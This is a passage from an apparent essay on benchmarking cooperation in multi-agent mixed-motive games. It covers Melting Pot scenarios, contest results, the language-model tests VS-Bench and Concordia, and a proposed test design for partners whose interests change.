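| Starts with hare, but begins copying if the agent punishes it | Hunts hare at first, then stag |
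| Does the same, with occasional lapses | Hunts hare, then stag, and forgives the lapses |

Forgiveness matters because a single lapse can leave two strict copiers stuck taking turns hunting stag alone. Each then averages a payoff of 1, which is less than either would get by hunting hare every time.

"Punishing" a hare hunter by hunting hare is an odd idea in this game, since hunting hare earns 2 whatever the other player does. The punishment doesn't lower the partner's payoff, and it is also the agent's best reply. Returning to stag afterwards is harder, because an agent that has concluded its partner always hunts hare has no reason to try stag again. A failed attempt would lower its payoff by 2 once, while a successful one would raise it by 2 in every later encounter.

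#### The partner who switches

Suppose the switching partner hunts stag in five encounters and hare in the next five. An agent that always hunts stag gets 20 in total, as does one that always hunts hare. An agent that starts with stag and switches to hare after its first failed hunt gets 28. An agent that predicts its partner's next choice from the partner's most common past choice is still hunting stag at the end, and gets 20.

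The right response to a switch depends on the game. Melting Pot 2.0 has a similar partner in Chicken, who plays "dove" (the cooperative choice) for a while and then "hawk". Two doves get 3 each, two hawks get nothing, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 2. Over the same ten encounters, an agent that copies its partner gets 17 and one that always plays dove gets 25. An agent that plays hawk until the partner switches to hawk, and then plays dove, gets the highest score, 35. Rewarding cooperation and retaliating against defection is therefore not the best strategy in all of these tests.

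These switches are not alignment shifts, because the payoffs stay the same. The stag hunter's switch tests how quickly an agent notices a new strategy, but an agent needs more than that when its partner finds a better axe.

### Scores from 2021 to 2023

The first Melting Pot results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much an agent's rank can depend on its company. Leibo and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps per game with three algorithms. They also trained "prosocial" versions, which shared all rewards equally. These were some of the average returns in the eight-player Stag Hunt:

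| Agent | With its training group | Visiting stag hunters | Visiting hare hunters | Visiting bots that never forgive a hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, a standard algorithm | 29.8 | 34.2 | 28.6 | 39.3 |
| OPRE, designed for several agents | 29.5 | 34.1 | 26.4 | 40.4 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 41.6 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 27.7 |
| Exploiter | – | 65.9 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| Random | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

Prosocial OPRE scored best of all the agents in training, but worst, apart from random play, when it visited either stag hunters or hare hunters. Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. This fits the result with hare hunters but not the one with stag hunters, since none of those bots defects. Agents with a shared reward gained from other players' hunts as well as their own, so they may have come to rely on familiar partners to collect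 tokens or start encounters.

In Melting Pot 2.0, prosocial agents were among the best in Stag Hunt. The new set of scenarios gave focal agents more opportunities to cooperate with each other, but the training set-up had also changed. The change in training may also explain why the three algorithms finished in a different order. A3C, renamed ACB, rose from last to first on average, which Agapiou and colleagues attribute mainly to an added component that keeps large and small rewards on a similar scale. A ranking of algorithms can evidently depend on training details as well as on the partners.

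#### The contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) reports on a 2023 competition with over 600 participants. The competition used four Melting Pot games: Cleanup, a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about dividing territory, and one in which sixteen players benefit from planting berries of a single colour but disagree about which. The organisers created 51 new scenarios and ran each final entry 80 times on every one. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best Melting Pot 2.0 baseline.

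The successful entries included handwritten rules, altered rewards, and combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning. The contest therefore shows that better policies for these games exist, but it is weaker evidence that agents can learn them from experience. For example, someone who understands Cleanup can write a sensible cleaning rule for a program that learns nothing about other players.

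The teams also had some exposure to the final scenarios. During a ten-day practice phase, they could adjust their agents after seeing scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios. Comparing each team's results on those 12 with its results on the other 39 would show whether those adjustments helped.

A high score doesn't always mean that an agent cooperated, because the score excludes the bots' returns. In the 2021 version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an A3C agent visiting unconditional cooperators averaged 30.9, while its prosocial version averaged 5.7. The first agent scored higher by exploiting the cooperators, which the scenario's designers describe as rational. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares focal and background returns for the top twelve teams and supports using other measures alongside the focal average.

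Later researchers have used Melting Pot in different ways. *CoDreamer* (2024) trains and evaluates agents on four of the original games, leaves out the test scenarios, and replaces individual rewards with their sum. Its agents did much better than independent PPO, but this is little evidence of how they would act with unfamiliar partners. Wang and colleagues tested agents with unfamiliar partners, but only ones with fixed policies.

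### Language models in mixed-motive games

*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) tested language-model agents in Melting Pot. Later tests often use games adapted for such models. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in 2025, used ten games, three of them mixed-motive, to test fifteen models that can read images. In Monster Hunt, one of the mixed-motive games, an agent can safely eat apples alone or risk fighting a monster that takes two players to defeat. A score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a reference agent.

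| Model | All ten games | Coin Dilemma | Monster Hunt | Battle of the Colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.4 | −0.4 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | −9.6 | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 12.9 | 33.1 | 24.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.8 | 17.8 | 11.2 | 0.5 |

OpenAI's o3 came first overall, but on the three mixed-motive games it averaged 13.4, behind UI-TARS-1.5 with 23.9 and Gemini with 15.2. In a separate test, o3 correctly predicted other players' next moves in Coin Dilemma 59% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so its problem in that game was probably not a failure to understand them. Xu and colleagues found that o3 was good at collecting coins but more self-interested than the best open model. Telling it to be cooperative or selfish changed its behaviour considerably, so these scores partly reflect the prompt.

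The 26 people who played the ten games averaged 62.7. All the models are at least a year old, however, and the gap between people and current models may be quite different. VS-Bench is also less informative than Melting Pot about adapting to strangers, because models played either copies of themselves or conventional programs, depending on the game.

The 2024 Concordia contest followed Melting Pot more closely. In Concordia, agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a program called the game master decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes five settings: friends choosing a pub, haggling, forming a state, collective action by workers, and a reality show. Agents again appeared as residents and visitors, among background players such as naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional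 cooperators.

Entrants supplied only the software around the language model, such as its memory and instructions, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger model. This suited one of the organisers' aims stated in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, to learn which agent designs lead to more cooperation. The organisers rated the entries on new scenarios with the Elo system used in chess, then the top five played one another to decide the winner. Each finalist's result therefore depended on which other entries reached the last round, just as the guard's score depends on q.

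*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that the agents had moderate success in negotiation but did poorly where they had to persuade others or enforce norms. The organisers chose only situations in which an agent does well if and only if it finds opportunities for mutual gain. This is a reasonable way to measure cooperation, but it leaves out the diamond phase, where there are no such opportunities and an agent has to recognise that.

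A language model's performance also depends on its partners. A leaderboard based on single-model teams would not have shown how much less Claude Opus 5.5 earned in Guo and colleagues' mixed cleaning team.

### How much scripted strangers can show

Background players reflect their designers' assumptions about how strangers behave. The clearest example is a Melting Pot game in which two players have to guard the two entrances of an orchard and trust each other not to overharvest. Leibo and colleagues didn't know how to train agents that trust each other, so they penalised bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot then guarded one entrance and picked apples on its own side. The scenario tests whether an agent can work with a partner that behaves this way. An agent that uses a different but equally good arrangement, such as taking turns at the entrances, might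 score badly.

Bots can also produce misleading scores. In one cooking scenario in Melting Pot 2.0, the random agent outscored every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent bots. In Coins, random play scored so badly that all the trained agents looked good after rescaling, although none had learned to cooperate. Reading the raw returns and watching some of the games would reveal both problems.

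A fixed set of scenarios becomes easier over time. Melting Pot is open source, so only researchers' honesty prevents them from training on the test bots. A language model's training data may also include a public description of the partner that switches from stag to hare. Creating new bots for each round of testing would help, and Leibo and colleagues suggest building them from the latest agents.

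Another objection is that a partner who changes its behaviour on a schedule differs from one who changes in response to the agent. Melting Pot partly answers this, since six of the ten Stag Hunt partners respond to the agent's choices, and one bot in Cleanup cleans only while at least two others do. But these bots follow fixed rules and have nothing to gain or lose. A bot programmed to hunt hare forever after one offence will refuse an offer that would benefit both players, whereas a partner with its own interests might accept.

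### A test for alignment shifts

In a Minecraft-like world, a researcher could separate a change in a partner's behaviour from a change in its interests by varying each independently. In the grove, the four combinations call for different responses:

| | Partner keeps sparing | Partner starts felling |
|---|---|---|
| **Axes stay equal** | Keep sparing | Fell for a while, then try sparing again |
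| **Partner gets a better axe** | Keep sparing, and perhaps offer some logs in advance | Offer logs in return for sparing, and fell if the partner refuses |

The partner who switches from stag to hare belongs in the top right-hand cell. An agent that responds only to behaviour would treat both right-hand cells the same, even though felling does not punish a partner with a better axe.

The test would need partners that can accept an offer. If a scripted partner fells every tree regardless of what it receives, an agent that offers it 1.5 logs loses them, and the test would penalise the best idea available. Partners trained on their own rewards in the same world would have a reason to change their behaviour and to change it back. Including language models and people as partners would add habits that the designers hadn't thought of.

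To test whether an agent understands its own part in a betrayal, the researcher could compare pairs of runs. In one run, the agent grabs the diamond and its partner refuses to guard the door because of it. In the other, the agent accepts a coin toss, but the researcher makes the partner refuse on the same night. Giving something back makes sense in the first run and much less in the second, so an agent that behaves identically in both is probably responding only to the refusal.

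Besides matching the agents' skills beforehand, the researcher would have to settle several practical details:

- The axe should turn up at different times, so that agents can't simply learn the hour of the switch.
- The agent should be able to see the axe in some runs but not in others. If it adapts only when the axe is visible, the difficulty lies in inferring the cause from behaviour.

- New partners should come before new maps. The Neural MMO contest described by Suárez and colleagues changed tasks, maps and opponents together, which is a good test of general ability but makes it hard to tell which change caused a failure.

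Evaluators should report results separately for each cell and kind of partner, because a single average depends on how many of each the designers included. For example, if nine partners in ten stay loyal, an agent that never adapts will have an excellent average score.

Such a test would be practical in a fast world but slow in the original game. The Melting Pot contest ran 4,080 episodes per final entry. If each episode lasted one Minecraft day, evaluating one agent at the speeds Malagón and colleagues measured would take about 16 days on a single copy of MineDojo and about 10 hours on a single copy of Craftium. Language models would take longer in either, because the game has to wait for their replies.
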